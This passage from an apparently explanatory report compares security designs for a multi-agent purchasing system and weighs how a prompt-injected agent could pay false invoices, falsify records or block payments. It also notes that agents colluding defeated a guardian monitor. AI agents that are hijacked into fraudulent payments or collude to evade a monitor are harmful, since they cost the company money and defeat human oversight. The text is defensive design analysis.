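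A broker that carries every message has a betweenness of 1, the same as the purchasing department's orchestrator, but an influence graph that includes only agents would omit it. A broker can be an ordinary program that doesn't follow instructions in the messages it carries, so prompt injection can't hijack it. It can still have conventional flaws, like those in OpenAI's internal package service, so a company should include every shared service in its influence graph and keep each one simple.

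### Sensitive tools in one place or several

The label-creep simulation by Gregory and colleagues showed that information-flow control gives designers a reason to concentrate sensitive tools in a few agents. For example, suppose five agents make four tool calls each, four of the 20 calls are sensitive, and the agents don't pass on any results.

| Arrangement | Calls under the restrictive label | Sensitive tools lost if one agent is hijacked |
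|---|---|---|
| One agent makes all four sensitive calls | 4 of 20 | Up to 4 |
| Four agents each start with one sensitive call | 16 of 20 | At most 1 |

The first arrangement leaves most agents free to work but makes one agent a valuable target. The second limits what an attacker can get from any one agent, but it restricts nearly all of them.

The purchasing department can avoid part of this conflict because its secrecy labels come from reading data, while its largest losses come from taking actions. One agent could hold all the tools that read balances and contracts but have no power to make payments. A separate payment agent would receive only an amount and an account number. The reading agent would still be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal information, so it should have no way to contact outsiders.

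### Three designs for the purchasing department

Suppose that every version of the department has good sandboxes, a daily payment budget of €20,000 and a person who confirms new bank details. The company could then organise its agents in three ways:

- **Guarded orchestrator:** The department keeps its present star. The orchestrator decides what to pay and carries every message.
- **Divided peers:** The five workers pass tasks directly to one another, and staff can send a request to any of them. The payment agent asks the checker for approval but holds the whole payment key.
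- **Thin orchestrator:** The orchestrator only chooses which worker acts next. An ordinary program carries the messages, with references in place of sensitive contents. A payment needs key shares from the payment agent and from a conventional verifier, which reads the invoices and contracts itself.

| | Guarded orchestrator | Divided peers | Thin orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that take requests or outside text | 2 | 5 | 2 |
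| Links between agents | 5 | 10 | 5, all through the program |
| Worst single compromise of an agent | The orchestrator gets invented or duplicate invoices paid, up to €20,000 a day | The payment agent pays false invoices itself, up to €20,000 a day | An agent blocks payments, or falsifies a record that the verifier trusts |
| Visibility | The orchestrator sees everything, but may be the compromised agent | Nobody sees a whole task without a signed record | The program logs each hand-off, and the verifier sees each payment in full |
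| Running cost | About 3.8 times a single agent's turns | About 3.6 times | Unmeasured; cheaper routing, but more software to build and maintain |

The cost figures are only a rough guide, because the agent teams that Kim and colleagues studied did other kinds of work. Still, they suggest that removing the orchestrator saves very little.

Of the three designs, the thin orchestrator best limits the damage from the worst single compromise, provided the verifier uses records that no single agent can change. If the ledger agent can edit the invoices, hijacking it could still cost €20,000 a day. Much of this design's advantage comes from the split key, which the company could add to either of the other designs. The thin orchestrator also adds two new hubs, the message program and the verifier, and a bug in either could stop every payment.

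Workers in this design see only small steps, a weakness it shares with the star teams that completed so many harmful web tasks. The company could show the checker each full request and allow it only to refuse or stay silent. The checker would collect many labels, but they would hardly matter because it could do nothing else. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, and the guardian failed against colluding agents, so a model with access to more history may still miss the harm.

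A guarded orchestrator suits work with small, reversible actions, where the next step often depends on the content of a message. It is also the easiest design for a small company to run, and one strong model can judge each request as a whole. The company has to be able to withstand the worst thing the orchestrator could do within its budget.

Divided peers make most sense when the agents belong to different organisations and none would accept another's orchestrator. As Reid and colleagues point out, failures between such agents can fall outside any single organisation's controls, so the organisations need signed records and an agreed auditor from the start. Peers also suit work that has to continue when one agent fails, if someone can check the results with little effort before anyone acts on them.

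The thin orchestrator is the best choice when one company owns all the agents, the steps are mostly predictable, and a program can check the dangerous actions against reliable records. Supplier payments fit this description well. For contract negotiation, a guarded orchestrator with a person approving the final text would probably be safer, because a program can't check whether the terms are sensible.
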